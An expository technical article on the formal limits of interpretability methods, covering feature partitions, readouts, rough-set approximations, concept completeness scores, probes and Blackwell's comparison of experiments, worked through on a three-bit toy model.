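# Formal limits on what interpretability methods can distinguish in a neural network's behaviour

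## Features, cells and two kinds of indistinguishability

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, why a neural network produces its outputs. Some methods score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Others look for recognisable concepts among the network's internal numbers, or change those numbers and record how the output changes. Every such method describes the network through a limited set of features or measurements. If two things match on all of them, their explanations are the same even when the things themselves differ, and reading the explanations more carefully will not reveal the difference. Researchers can state this limit exactly, and they have proved how far it extends for several families of methods.

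The mathematics requires little more than functions and ways of dividing a set into groups. A neural network here is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a sentence, and returns an output. For language models that choose their words partly at random, Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, counts the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) as part of the input, so that the same input always gives the same output.

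### What counts as a feature

Researchers use the word "feature" in at least three ways. In the simplest, a feature is a property of inputs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples.

A feature can also be a direction in activation space. Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers suppose that a network stores a property such as "mentions a dog" along one direction, so that the activations are roughly a sum of such directions, each scaled by the value of its property. This idea, called the linear representation hypothesis, has not been established.

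Finally, a feature can be a unit of a learned dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what each feature responds to only after training.

In all three usages, a feature assigns a value to every input, and this matters more here than their differences. It holds for directions and dictionary units because the network computes its activations from the input.

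### A model on three bits

A very small model M illustrates all the definitions. It takes three bits (a, b, c) as input, and all eight possible inputs are equally likely. It outputs 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, or when all three bits are 1. The string 101 stands for a = 1, b = 0, c = 1.

| Input | Output of M | Cell made by feature a | Cell made by features a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | a = 0 | a = 0, b = 0 |
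| 001 | 0 | a = 0 | a = 0, b = 0 |
| 010 | 1 | a = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | a = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 |
| 100 | 1 | a = 1 | a = 1, b = 0 |
| 101 | 1 | a = 1 | a = 1, b = 0 |
| 110 | 0 | a = 1 | a = 1, b = 1 |
| 111 | 1 | a = 1 | a = 1, b = 1 |

M outputs 1 on five of the eight inputs. The bit c changes the output only when a and b are both 1.

### From features to cells

A feature map is the function that takes each input to the values of the chosen features. For features φ₁ to φₖ, it is φ(x) = (φ₁(x), …, φₖ(x)). If the chosen features are a and b, the feature map takes 110 to (1, 1).

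Two inputs are indistinguishable when every chosen feature takes the same value on both, that is, when φ(x) = φ(x′). For the features a and b, the inputs 110 and 111 are indistinguishable. A cell is the set of all inputs indistinguishable from a given input, and the cells together form the feature partition. Feature a alone produces two cells of four inputs each, while a and b together produce four cells of two.

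The output partition groups the inputs by the output M gives them. Here it has one cell of five inputs and one of three.

One partition refines another, or is finer than it, when each of its cells lies inside a cell of the other. The partition made by a and b refines the partition made by a alone. It does not refine the output partition, because the cell {110, 111} contains one input with output 0 and one with output 1. Mahran notes that refinement does not rank every pair of partitions. For example, neither the partition made by a alone nor the one made by b alone is finer than the other, because a separates 000 from 100 and merges 000 with 010, while b does the reverse.

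Two partitions always have a join, which is the coarsest partition that refines both. The join of the partitions given by two sets of features separates two inputs whenever either set does. When the features are parts of the input, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows that an input's cell in the join is the intersection of its cells under each set. For example, the input 110 shares its first bit, a, with 100, 101 and 111, and its second bit, b, with 010, 011 and 111. Only 111 is on both lists, so the joint cell is {110, 111}. Adding a feature can therefore split a cell but never enlarge it.

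*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) calls the members of a cell the "admissible completions" of a partly specified input. Work of this kind uses cells to define when an explanation of one prediction is good enough. Ignatiev and colleagues count a set of features as sufficient for a prediction if every input in the cell receives that same prediction. By this test, a and b suffice to explain why M outputs 1 on 100, since M also outputs 1 on 101, but they do not suffice to explain its output on 110.

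### Readouts

Predicting what the model does from feature values requires a rule, called a readout. For example, "predict 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1" is a readout for the features a and b.

*A Formal Approach to Explainability* (Wolf, Galanti and Hazan, 2019) uses a similar idea to define a valid explanation. Some function must recover the model's output from the explanation, up to a small error. The explanation may depend on the model's output as well as on the input, so it could pass this test by repeating the output. A feature map takes only the input, but its definition still allows the model's output to be chosen as a feature. A good explanation must therefore be accurate and also use features that people can understand, a requirement that Wolf and colleagues accept is hard to formalize.

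A readout gives one answer per cell. Mahran proves the general result that if two inputs produce the same feature values, any function of those values returns the same result for both. A readout from a and b must therefore give 110 and 111 the same prediction, which is wrong for one of them. The lowest error any readout can achieve depends on the features and the model together.

A poor readout can also lose information that the features contain, and this loss is separate from the one the cells impose. Shi and colleagues work through a case in which a layer stores two on-off properties, f₁ and f₂, in a single number h = f₁ − f₂. If only f₁ is on, h is 1; if only f₂ is on, h is −1; if both are off or both are on, h is 0. The last two cases share a cell, so no readout can separate them. Suppose each property is on independently with probability p. A readout that treats positive h as f₁ and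 negative h as f₂ is wrong only when both are on, and it accounts for a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each property's variance, about 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout accounts for at most half, however rare the properties are. Most of its error comes from the restriction to linear rules and very little from the cells. Someone who measured only the linear readout could conclude that the layer had failed to store the properties.

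### Indistinguishable inputs and indistinguishable models

So far, "indistinguishable" has described two inputs to one model. Two models can also be indistinguishable under a method, meaning that the method returns the same result for both. The two relations are easy to confuse because both can limit the same explanation at once. Indistinguishable inputs limit what an explanation can predict about a known model, while indistinguishable models limit what a method can establish about which model someone has.

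A limit of the first kind produces one of the second. Suppose a method returns, for each cell, the share of inputs on which the model outputs 1. With a and b as features, its result for M is 0, 1, 1 and one half. Let M′ be the model that swaps M's outputs on 110 and 111, giving 1 on 110 and 0 on 111, and agrees with M everywhere else. The share in that cell is still one half, so the method returns the same result for both models even though they disagree on a quarter of all inputs. The same swap works whenever a cell contains two equally likely inputs with different outputs.

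There are 256 ways to assign 0 or 1 to eight inputs. With *a* as the only feature, the method shows that the model outputs 1 on two of the four inputs in one cell and on three of the four in the other. Six arrangements fit the first cell and four fit the second, so 24 of the 256 possible models match this result.

| Features in use | Number of cells | Models with the same result as M (M included) |
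|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 56 |
| a | 2 | 24 |
| a and b | 4 | 2 |
| a, b and c | 8 | 1 |

The construction depends on the inputs being equally likely. If 110 were twice as likely as 111, the weighted share of 1s in their cell would be one third for M and two thirds for M′. The method would then tell the models apart, although the two inputs would still be indistinguishable. Changing the probabilities would not help a method that tries only one input from each cell, because it has no record of what the model does on the rest.

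The converse is false, because a method whose features separate every input can still discard that detail afterwards. For example, a method that reads all three bits but reports only the overall share of 1s again leaves 56 candidates. Two networks can also produce identical outputs through different internal steps, and a method that records only outputs cannot tell them apart, whatever features it uses.

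A probe is a function that reads some quantity off a network's activations. Mahran points out that if a probe returns different values on two inputs, the network must represent those inputs differently. If it returns the same value, the network may still represent them differently, unless the probe preserves everything in the activations. For example, a probe that recovers only a and b from a network computing M returns the same value on 110 and 111, even though the network distinguishes these inputs, since its outputs on them differ.

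### Where the formal tools come from

Both halves of this vocabulary come from outside neural network research. The treatment of indistinguishable inputs goes back to rough set theory, which the Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced in 1982 for data that describes objects through a fixed list of attributes. Objects with the same recorded information are "indiscernible", and Pawlak wrote in *Data Analysis with Rough Set Theory* that this relation is the mathematical basis of the theory. *Towards a Logic of Affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a table of six television sets, two of which are indiscernible because the table lists the same price band, guarantee, sound and screen size for both.

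Rough sets can also describe a group of objects that contains only part of some cells. An object certainly belongs to the group if its whole cell does, and possibly belongs if only part of its cell does. For example, the group could be the inputs on which M outputs 1. Given a and b, the inputs 010, 011, 100 and 101 certainly belong, and 110 and 111 are in doubt. Given a alone, all eight inputs are in doubt.

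The same thing happens in real tables. *Expected Confidence Dependency* (Rasouli and Karamikabir, 2025) uses an example with fourteen job applicants. Willingness to relocate divides them into two cells, and adding communication skill makes six. Applicants 5 and 12 match on all five attributes, but only applicant 5 got the job, so no rule based on those attributes can reproduce all the hiring decisions. (The paper lists the two applicants as separate, which looks like a slip.)

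The other tool comes from statistics and concerns when one source of information is better than another. In Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), someone observes the outcome of an experiment, chooses an action and suffers a loss that depends on an unknown state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if every expected loss attainable with the second is attainable with the first, whatever the actions and losses are. Blackwell credited this definition to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He compared it with the condition that someone who has the first experiment's outcome can simulate the second experiment by processing that outcome, without knowing the state. He showed that this condition implies greater informativeness, but proved the converse only for two possible states. Sherman and Stein then proved the two conditions equivalent for experiments with finitely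 many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof that removed this restriction.

In interpretability, the feature values correspond to the experiment's outcome, the model's output to the unknown state, and the readout to the rule for choosing an action. Anyone who has the values of a finer feature map can compute those of a coarser one. This is the simplest form of the mechanical condition, which Blackwell's theorem connects to the quality of predictions.

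### Why the limit matters for prediction

People often use an explanation to predict what a network will do on new inputs. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. At the lowest level, some decoder can read the feature from the activations more accurately than a guess made without them. At the highest, a feature-based explanation predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. Predicting what a network will do on new inputs requires evidence near the top of this scale.

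Suppose an auditor tests M on 000, 010, 100 and 110, one input from each cell of a and b. The outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which fit the explanation "M outputs 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1". Sixteen of the 256 possible models give these four outputs. Over all eight inputs, the explanation is wrong once, on 111. If c is always 1 where the model is used, the explanation is wrong one time in four, and if someone chooses inputs to defeat it, it can be wrong every time. Repeating the four tests would not reveal the problem, and neither would examining a and b more closely, because they have the same values on 111 as on 110, which the auditor has already tested.

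## What a fixed set of features can express about a model

The auditor's mistake on 111 is one case of a general rule, which gives an exact condition for when features are enough to predict the output and a way to measure the shortfall when they are not.

### When features determine the output

Mahran's result about readouts implies that any function computable from the feature values alone is constant on each cell. The converse also holds. If a function is constant on each cell, it can be computed from a table that records its value at one input from each cell. The feature values of a new input identify its cell, and the table gives the function's value there. Any input from the cell can be used to fill in the table, because the function takes the same value throughout the cell. Mahran says that such a function "factors through" the feature map, meaning that it equals the feature map followed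 by a readout.

The model's output is a function of the inputs, so the result applies to it. Features determine the output exactly when the model is constant on each cell or, equivalently, when the feature partition refines the output partition. The condition fails if even one cell contains inputs with different outputs. For M and the features a and b, that cell is {110, 111}.

Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, make this condition part of a logic for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. They call a classifier definite with respect to a set of input variables if any two inputs that agree on those variables get the same output. Their example is a loan classifier that accepts applicants only if they are employed and either male or property owners. A fourth variable, whether the applicant lives in the city centre, plays no part in the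 decision, so the classifier is definite with respect to the other three.

Liu and Lorini compare only inputs that can occur, which can change whether a set of features determines the output. If c were always 1, M would have four possible inputs and would output 1 whenever a or b was 1, so a and b would determine its output. They don't determine it now only because c can also be 0.

Two feature maps always meet the condition, but neither is useful. The first is the complete input. Liu and Lorini show that adding variables never makes a classifier lose definiteness, and that with finitely many variables the full set always suffices. With infinitely many variables, sometimes no finite set does. Their example is a classifier that outputs 1 when every variable is 1 and 0 when exactly one variable is 0. For any finite set, if all variables are 1, switching one outside the set to 0 changes the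 output. The second feature map is the model's own output, which predicts the model's behaviour perfectly but explains nothing about it.

All other sufficient partitions lie between these two. Of the 4,140 ways to divide eight inputs into cells, 260 refine M's output partition, because its cell of five inputs can be divided in 52 ways and its cell of three in 5. One of the 260 comes from two features that a person could easily use, "exactly one of a and b is 1" and "all three bits are 1". The condition does not favour it over the other 259, most of which have no readable description.

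### What features establish when they do not suffice

A yes-or-no statement about feature values is true on some cells and false on the rest. In rough set theory, a set made up of whole cells is called definable. The features a and b make four cells, so they can express 16 of the 256 possible sets of inputs. They cannot express the set on which M outputs 1, because it has five inputs and any set made up of whole two-input cells has an even number.

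Two definable sets bound it as tightly as possible, one from inside and one from outside. The lower approximation contains the inputs that certainly belong to the original set, which here are the four on which exactly one of a and b is 1. The upper approximation adds the two doubtful inputs, 110 and 111, and so contains the six on which at least one of a and b is 1. The doubtful inputs form the boundary.

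Each approximation corresponds to a true statement about M. M outputs 1 whenever exactly one of a and b is 1, and it outputs 1 only when at least one of them is 1. No statement about a and b alone can tighten either claim. Liu and Lorini's logic has an operator for each approximation. One marks an input when every input in its cell has a given property, and the other marks it when at least one input in its cell does.

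Rough set theorists summarise this with a single number, the share of inputs that lie in cells with only one output. Rasouli and Karamikabir call it the classical dependency, and it is 6/8 for M with a and b. Because one exception excludes a whole cell, the measure can make useful features look poor. In their table of fourteen job applicants, the score on a coding test determines the outcome for only the three who scored 0, all of whom were rejected. Yet predicting the more common outcome at each score gives the right answer for ten of the fourteen.

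### The error that no readout can remove

The within-cell error measures how large the shortfall is, and its value depends on the penalty for a wrong prediction. Let p be the probability that the model outputs 1 on an input drawn from a given cell, and let r be the readout's answer for that cell.

Under squared loss, the penalty is the squared difference between the answer and the output. Its average over the cell is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The best answer is therefore r = p, the average output in the cell. The remaining penalty is p(1 − p), the variance of the output inside the cell. The within-cell error is the average of this variance over the cells, weighted by their probabilities.

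If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the readout does best by giving the more common output, and it is correct with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Rasouli and Karamikabir's measure, expected confidence dependency, is the average of this probability over all cells.

For a readout that gives a probability, log loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the output that occurred. The average loss over the cell, −p log₂ r − (1 − p) log₂(1 − r), is again smallest at r = p, where it equals the entropy of the output within the cell. Averaging this entropy over cells gives the conditional entropy of the output given the features.

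| Penalty | Best answer for a cell | What remains | M with a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | Average output | Average within-cell variance | 1/16 |
| Wrong answers | Most common output | Share of inputs with the less common output | 1/8 (7/8 correct) |
| Log loss | Probability of output 1 | Conditional entropy | 0.25 bits |

All of M's error comes from the cell {110, 111}, which has probability 1/4. Within that cell, the variance is 1/4, the error rate is 1/2 and the entropy is 1 bit.

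Each of these errors is zero exactly when the features determine the output on every input that occurs. When the errors are above zero, they depend on how often each input occurs, whereas the approximations do not. Suppose c is 1 only one time in ten, while a and b remain fair and independent. The best readout is then right 97.5% of the time, the squared error falls to 0.0225 and the conditional entropy falls to about 0.12 bits, but the boundary still contains the same two inputs. An explanation can therefore have a low average error and still always fail on a rare input.

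The cell averages also don't determine which model produced them. In a cell of n equally likely inputs, k of which get output 1, there are "n choose k" ways to assign the outputs, and multiplying these numbers over the cells gives the number of models that fit. For a and b the product is 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, and the two models are M and M′. They have the same best readouts and the same within-cell errors, so improving the fit would not distinguish them. When the inputs are equally likely and the outputs are 0 or 1, the averages determine the model exactly when the within-cell error is zero.

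### Completeness scores

Researchers in concept-based explanation describe networks through properties such as "striped" or "has wheels", which they call concepts. The widely used method TCAV finds a direction in activation space that separates examples of a concept from other examples. It then reports how often a small step in that direction raises the network's score for a class. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that this shows only whether a concept is related to the prediction. Several concepts could each be mildly related while the most important one remains undiscovered.

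Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, had proposed a completeness score to detect such gaps. They cut a network at one layer and treat each concept as a direction in that layer's activation space. An input's concept scores measure how closely its activations match each direction, with low values set to zero. A function g converts the concept scores back into activations, and the rest of the original network converts these into a prediction. The completeness score is

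(best accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full network − accuracy of guessing),

where "best" means over all choices of g. A score of 1 means that the concepts support predictions as accurate as the network's own.

Here the concept scores are the feature map, and g together with the rest of the network is the readout. If the rest of the network can produce every class from some activations, keeping it does not lower the best possible score, because g can send each cell to activations that give the best answer for that cell. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a small network with 500 hidden units as g, so the measured score can fall short of what the concepts allow.

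In their example, the model outputs 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1, and the bits are independent and fair. If the concepts include every bit except one, each cell contains two equally likely inputs with different outputs, so the score drops to 0. An explanation can therefore name nearly everything the model uses and still predict its output no better than chance.

The score also depends on the baseline. If M's own outputs are the correct answers and the baseline is the accuracy of guessing, 1/2, the features a and b score 3/4. A readout with no features can still score 1/4 by always answering 1, which is right on 5/8 of inputs. Yeh and colleagues subtract the accuracy of guessing so that the lowest score is 0, but this works only when the classes are equally common. With 5/8 as the baseline, a and b score 2/3.

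On a set of film reviews, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 for a network that was right about 90% of the time. If guessing is right half the time, predictions made from the concepts alone are about 89% accurate. The score compares these predictions with the true labels, not with the network's outputs. The network is wrong on about 10% of reviews and the concept-based predictions on about 11%, so the two could disagree on anywhere from about 1% of reviews, if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, to about 21%, if their mistakes never overlap. The score is the same in either case, so it gives only a loose idea of how well the concepts reproduce the network's behaviour.

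Yeh and colleagues also tested that behaviour directly by appending phrases typical of one concept to the test reviews. The network's average prediction score was 0.516 beforehand. Phrases from the two negative concepts lowered it to 0.103 and 0.364, and phrases from the two positive concepts raised it to 0.594 and 0.678. The network clearly responds to the wording behind these concepts, but the test does not measure how much else it responds to.

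Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, replace the true labels with the model's outputs. Whether borrowers repay, they argue, is irrelevant to how an applicant's profession influences a model's loan decisions. For one concept with two values and a model with two outputs, they also show that nobody needs to train g. Write the outputs as −1 and +1. If the average output in a cell is m, the more common output has a share of (1 + |m|)/2. The best accuracy is therefore

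1/2 + 1/2 × (the average of |m| over the cells, weighted by their probabilities).

The same algebra applies to any number of cells. For M with the feature a, the cell averages are 0 and 1/2, so the best accuracy is 5/8, the same as always answering 1. For the single concept "exactly one of a and b is 1", the averages are 1 and −1/2, and the best accuracy is 7/8. Anyone with inputs labelled for the concept can calculate this accuracy by counting.

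Feng and colleagues conclude that completeness measures whether concepts are sufficient for a prediction, and that TCAV measures whether they are necessary. In M, "exactly one of a and b is 1" is sufficient for output 1 and describes the lower approximation, while "at least one of a and b is 1" is necessary and describes the upper. The case for TCAV is weaker than the case for completeness, because the proof concerns a modified version of TCAV at a network's last layer and requires all inputs in the class to have nearly identical activations, a condition few real classes would meet.

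### Bounding the error through reconstruction

Searching over all readouts is impossible for a large network. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, derive a bound from something easier to measure. Many methods that discover concepts automatically, including sparse autoencoders, have an encoder that turns activations into concept values and a decoder that turns these back into approximate activations. Kůr and colleagues compare three errors, each a root mean square over inputs:

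- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations and the decoder's version of them.
- The fidelity error is the difference between the network's output and the output it gives when it continues from the decoder's version.
- The model completeness error is the smallest difference from the network's output that any readout of the concept values can achieve.

The square of the model completeness error is the within-cell error under squared loss, summed over the outputs if there are several. For M with a and b, this square is 1/16, so the model completeness error is 1/4. Unlike Yeh and colleagues' score, the model completeness error measures how well concepts recover the network's outputs rather than the true labels.

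The bound takes two steps. Decoding the concept values and running the rest of the network is one possible readout, so the best readout does at least as well, and the completeness error cannot exceed the fidelity error. For the next step, Kůr and colleagues assume that the rest of the network is Lipschitz: there is a constant L such that moving the activations by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. The fidelity error is then at most L times the reconstruction error. Together,

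completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

If the decoder recovers the activations exactly, the completeness error is zero even without the Lipschitz assumption.

A small network for M shows how loose the bound can be. One layer stores the three bits unchanged, and the rest of the network computes a + b − 2ab + abc, which equals M on all eight inputs. The encoder keeps a and b, and the decoder fills in 1/2 for c, so the reconstruction is off by 1/2 on every input. The output changes only when a and b are both 1, where it becomes 1/2 instead of 0 or 1, so the fidelity error is 1/4. This equals the completeness error, because the decoded values produce the average output in each cell. For bit values between 0 and 1, the smallest valid L is √3, so the bound is about 0.87, more than three times the true error. Most of the reconstruction error is in c on inputs where c does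 not affect the output.

Kůr and colleagues found that the bound on fidelity error was similarly loose for a real network, the image classifier ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet photographs. They extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts with each of five methods and repeated this on three random samples of 25,000 images, fitting on half of each sample and measuring on the other half. The bound held every time. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Reconstruction errors were mostly in directions to which the final layer is insensitive. At the earlier stage, errors at different places in the image also partly cancelled when the network averaged over them.

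The completeness error is harder to estimate. Kůr and colleagues trained alternative readouts on the concept values, and these reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%. This gives an upper bound on the completeness error but not a lower bound, because an untested readout might do much better, especially when real-valued concepts give almost every image its own cell. The clearest result comes from k-means, which sorts activations into clusters. Just before the final layer, nearly every image belonged to only one cluster, and the decoded readout returned the network's average output for that cluster. No readout can have a lower squared error than this, and none of the trained alternatives did.

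The experiment covers only the last part of the network, where the constant L has a simple formula. For earlier layers, researchers can multiply bounds for the individual layers, but Kůr and colleagues note that the product may be very conservative.

Under the bound, a small reconstruction error guarantees nearly complete concepts, but a large one does not show that they are incomplete. For example, the model's output, used as the only concept, has a completeness error of zero but usually reconstructs the activations badly. Keeping every activation unchanged reconstructs them perfectly, but this repeats the case of keeping the complete input, one layer deeper. Kůr and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not establish whether concepts have a readable meaning or help anyone simulate the model.

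### What a probe's negative result shows

A probe and the layers before it together form a feature map, so a probe that returns the same value on two inputs may have mapped two different internal states to that value. Mahran makes an exception for probes that preserve everything in the activations, but most probes preserve far less. A linear concept detector of the kind TCAV uses gives the same output for all activations on the same side of a flat boundary.

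The model's outputs can show that a layer separates two inputs even when a probe leaves this unresolved. Suppose the rest of the network computes the output from one layer alone. Any inputs that the layer merges must then produce the same output, so the layer's partition must refine the output partition. In a network that computes M, every such layer therefore separates 110 from 111, whatever a probe returns.

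Even the results of a probe that loses no information need careful interpretation. Suppose the last layer of this network holds only the output bit. The best possible readout of c from that layer is right on five of the eight inputs, barely better than guessing. This shows that c cannot be recovered in general from that layer, but not that the network ignores c. The layer gives 010 and 011 the same value, so no probe could separate them there, but it still separates 110 from 111, the only pair of inputs on which changing c alone changes the output.

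To show that a layer treats two inputs alike, a researcher needs to know how much the probe discards, and can use a decoder to check. If two inputs have the same concept values, the decoder returns the same reconstruction for both, so the distance between their activations is at most the sum of their reconstruction errors. In the network that stores the three bits, the errors for 110 and 111 are 1/2 each, and the activations are 1 apart. If the errors on a particular pair are close to zero, a negative result shows that the layer represents the two inputs almost identically. A low average error is not enough, because the errors on that pair may still be large. This check can't be used with a linear concept detector, which has no decoder.

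## When finer features must give better explanations

When a set of features merges inputs that the model treats differently, the obvious remedy is to record more features. This is guaranteed not to make the best predictions worse, whatever the model, exactly when the new feature partition refines the old one, meaning that any inputs the old features separated stay separated.

### The monotonicity theorem

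Suppose the partition from feature set A refines the partition from feature set B. Then the best readout from A has an average loss no greater than the best readout from B, for any model, loss function and input distribution.

This holds because every cell of A lies inside one cell of B. For any readout from B, we can define a readout from A that gives each cell of A the same output as the cell of B that contains it. The two readouts give the same output on every input, so their average losses are equal. Any loss achievable with B is therefore achievable with A.

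For example, the best readout from a under squared loss outputs 1/2 when a is 0 and 3/4 when a is 1. A readout from both a and b can give the same outputs by ignoring b, but for M, using b lowers the squared error from 7/32 to 1/16.

The proof places no conditions on the loss, which can penalise one kind of mistake more than another or count mistakes on some inputs more heavily. The proof also works for the largest loss over all inputs, because the copied readout matches the original on every input.

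*Revelation Control* (Wang, 2026) reaches the same result by another route, while studying when it is worth running short training trials on a network before choosing how to continue its training. Coarse information requires one action for a whole cell, while finer information allows each part of the cell to have its own best action. The average of these separate best values is at least as high as the best average that any single action can reach, which is a case of Jensen's inequality.

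### When the improvement is strict

A refinement can also leave the loss unchanged. Wang proves that, with finitely many actions, finer information adds no value exactly when some rule that uses only the coarse information is optimal even for someone who has the finer information. The loss therefore falls exactly when at least one coarse cell splits into parts, each with positive probability, and no single answer is best for all of them.

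Whether finer features improve an explanation can depend on the loss. Suppose we use both a and c as features of M, instead of a alone. The cell a = 1 splits into a part where M outputs 1 half the time (c = 0) and a part where M always outputs 1 (c = 1). If answers are scored as right or wrong, 1 is a best answer for both parts, so the accuracy stays at 5/8. Under squared loss, the best answers are 1/2 for c = 0 and 1 for c = 1, so the error falls from 7/32 to 3/16.

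Under squared loss there is also a simple formula for the gain. Suppose a yes-or-no feature splits a cell into two parts that hold shares q and 1 − q of its probability, with average outputs g₁ and g₀. The error in that cell then falls by

q(1 − q)(g₁ − g₀)².

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses an equivalent formula, scoring a set of input features by how often two inputs from the same cell get the same output. If the model outputs 1 with probability p in a cell, two inputs drawn independently from that cell get the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 − 2p(1 − p). For yes-or-no outputs, the score is therefore 1 minus twice the within-cell error.

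When we use b as well as a, the formula gives a fall of 1/4 in the cell a = 0, where b completely determines the output. In the cell a = 1, the averages are 1 and 1/2, so the fall is 1/16. Each cell has probability 1/2, so the total fall is 5/32.

Wang gives a different formula for a choice between two answers. Each coarse cell has two totals. The first is how much better answer 1 is than 0, summed over the parts where 1 is better, and the second is the same sum for 0. The gain in the cell is the smaller total. When b joins a, half of the cell a = 0 favours each answer, so both totals are 1/2. In the cell a = 1 no part favours 0, so there is no gain. Averaged over the two cells, the gain is 1/4, which raises the accuracy from 5/8 to 7/8. A feature can thus carry information about the output without improving a particular choice, because it never changes the best answer.

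### The converse

If A's partition does not refine B's, then B predicts some model's output better than A does. Some cell of A must contain two inputs, x and x′, that B separates. If a model outputs 1 on every input in the cell of B that contains x and 0 on all others, B determines its output, so the best readout from B makes no errors. A has the same feature values on x and x′, but the model's outputs on them differ, so every readout from A is wrong on at least one of them. As long as both inputs can occur, A does worse under squared loss, log loss or a count of wrong answers.

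The single feature "a differs from b" and the pair of features a and c illustrate this. The pair merges 100 with 110, which the single feature separates, and the single feature merges 000 with 001, which the pair separates. If a model outputs c, the pair predicts it perfectly and the single feature does no better than guessing. If a model outputs 1 when a differs from b, the reverse is true.

When every input has positive probability, the theorem and its converse imply that A refines B if and only if A's best readout is at least as good as B's for every model.

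### What the theorem settles for M

The table compares six sets of features for M, with all inputs equally likely.

| Features | Cells | Best accuracy | Squared error | Models with the same cell averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 5/8 | 15/64 | 56 |
| a | 2 | 5/8 | 7/32 | 24 |
| a and c | 4 | 5/8 | 3/16 | 8 |
| a and b | 4 | 7/8 | 1/16 | 2 |
| "a differs from b" | 2 | 7/8 | 3/32 | 4 |
| a, b and c | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

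Whenever one row refines another, the finer row has accuracy at least as high, squared error no higher, and no more matching models. The averages for the finer cells determine those for the coarser cells, so every model that matches the finer averages also matches the coarser ones.

A partition with more cells does not always predict better. The features a and c divide the inputs into four cells but predict M no more accurately than always answering 1, whereas "a differs from b" makes only two cells and predicts M correctly on 7/8 of inputs. Since neither partition refines the other, the theorem does not rank them.

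In most pairs of partitions, neither refines the other. The partitions of eight inputs form 8,567,730 pairs, and one partition refines the other in only 163,754 of them, about 2%. For the rest, the better choice depends on the model and has to be measured.

### Combining sets of features

If a researcher applies two interpretability methods to the same network, the second adds distinguishing power exactly when it separates at least one pair of inputs that the first merges. Otherwise the first method's partition of the inputs refines the second's, and their join is the first partition.

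For example, the feature "a differs from b" adds no distinguishing power to a and b together, but it does add some to a alone. It separates the inputs 100 and 110, which a does not, and its join with a is the partition made by a and b. More distinguishing power need not mean better predictions of a given model. Adding c to a separates more inputs but leaves the accuracy unchanged.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about explanations that are computed from the input features and the model's prediction and then shown to people. An ideal reader who already has the features and prediction could compute the explanation too, so receiving it cannot improve their best decision. An explanation can therefore help only because real readers may not extract the same information themselves.

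Pooling two explanations' features can also reveal more than pooling their predictions. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives an example with four equally likely states. One person knows whether the true state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and another knows whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. Each assigns probability 1/2 to the state being in {1, 4}, and hearing the other's probability changes nothing. If they shared what they had observed, they would know whether it is. Similarly, two explanations may each predict an output no better than chance, and averaging their predictions would not help, even though their features together determine the output.

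This makes it risky to choose features one at a time. Bit b lowers the squared error for M by only 1/64 on its own, but by 10/64 once a is present. Each of the three bits lowers the error by 1/64 at the first step, so a search for the best pair could start with c. It would then add a or b and stop at an error of 12/64, even though a and b together have an error of 4/64. A search based on accuracy would have even less information to guide it, because no single bit improves on a constant answer.

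Bassan and colleagues prove that the gain in their score from adding a feature never shrinks as other features join the set, provided the input features are independent. The growing value of b is an example. Adding b reduces the squared error by 1/64 alone, 2/64 after c, 10/64 after a and 12/64 after both. The result requires independence because if b were always a copy of a, it would add nothing once a was present, however useful it was alone.

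### Blackwell's theorem and garbling

The features discussed so far have a definite value on every input, but many real measurements are noisy. Blackwell's theorem extends the comparison to noisy measurements. The processing that simulates one measurement from another is called garbling. It changes a result by a random rule that depends only on that result, so it can destroy information but never add any.

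Cheng and Kim (2026), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, use a measurement with two possible results, low and high. In one state of the world it comes out low 80% of the time, and in the other 30%. If the states are equally likely, the best guess from the result is right 75% of the time. Now suppose someone replaces half of the low results with high ones, whatever the state. Low results then occur 40% and 15% of the time in the two states, and the best guess is right only 62.5% of the time.

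Blackwell's theorem states that measurement A is at least as good as measurement B for every decision exactly when B is a garbling of A. One direction follows from the earlier copying argument, since anyone who has A can garble it and then act as they would have with B. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) point out in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* that the other direction is much harder to prove. It was easy for partitions, because two inputs that one partition separates and the other merges were enough to build the required model.

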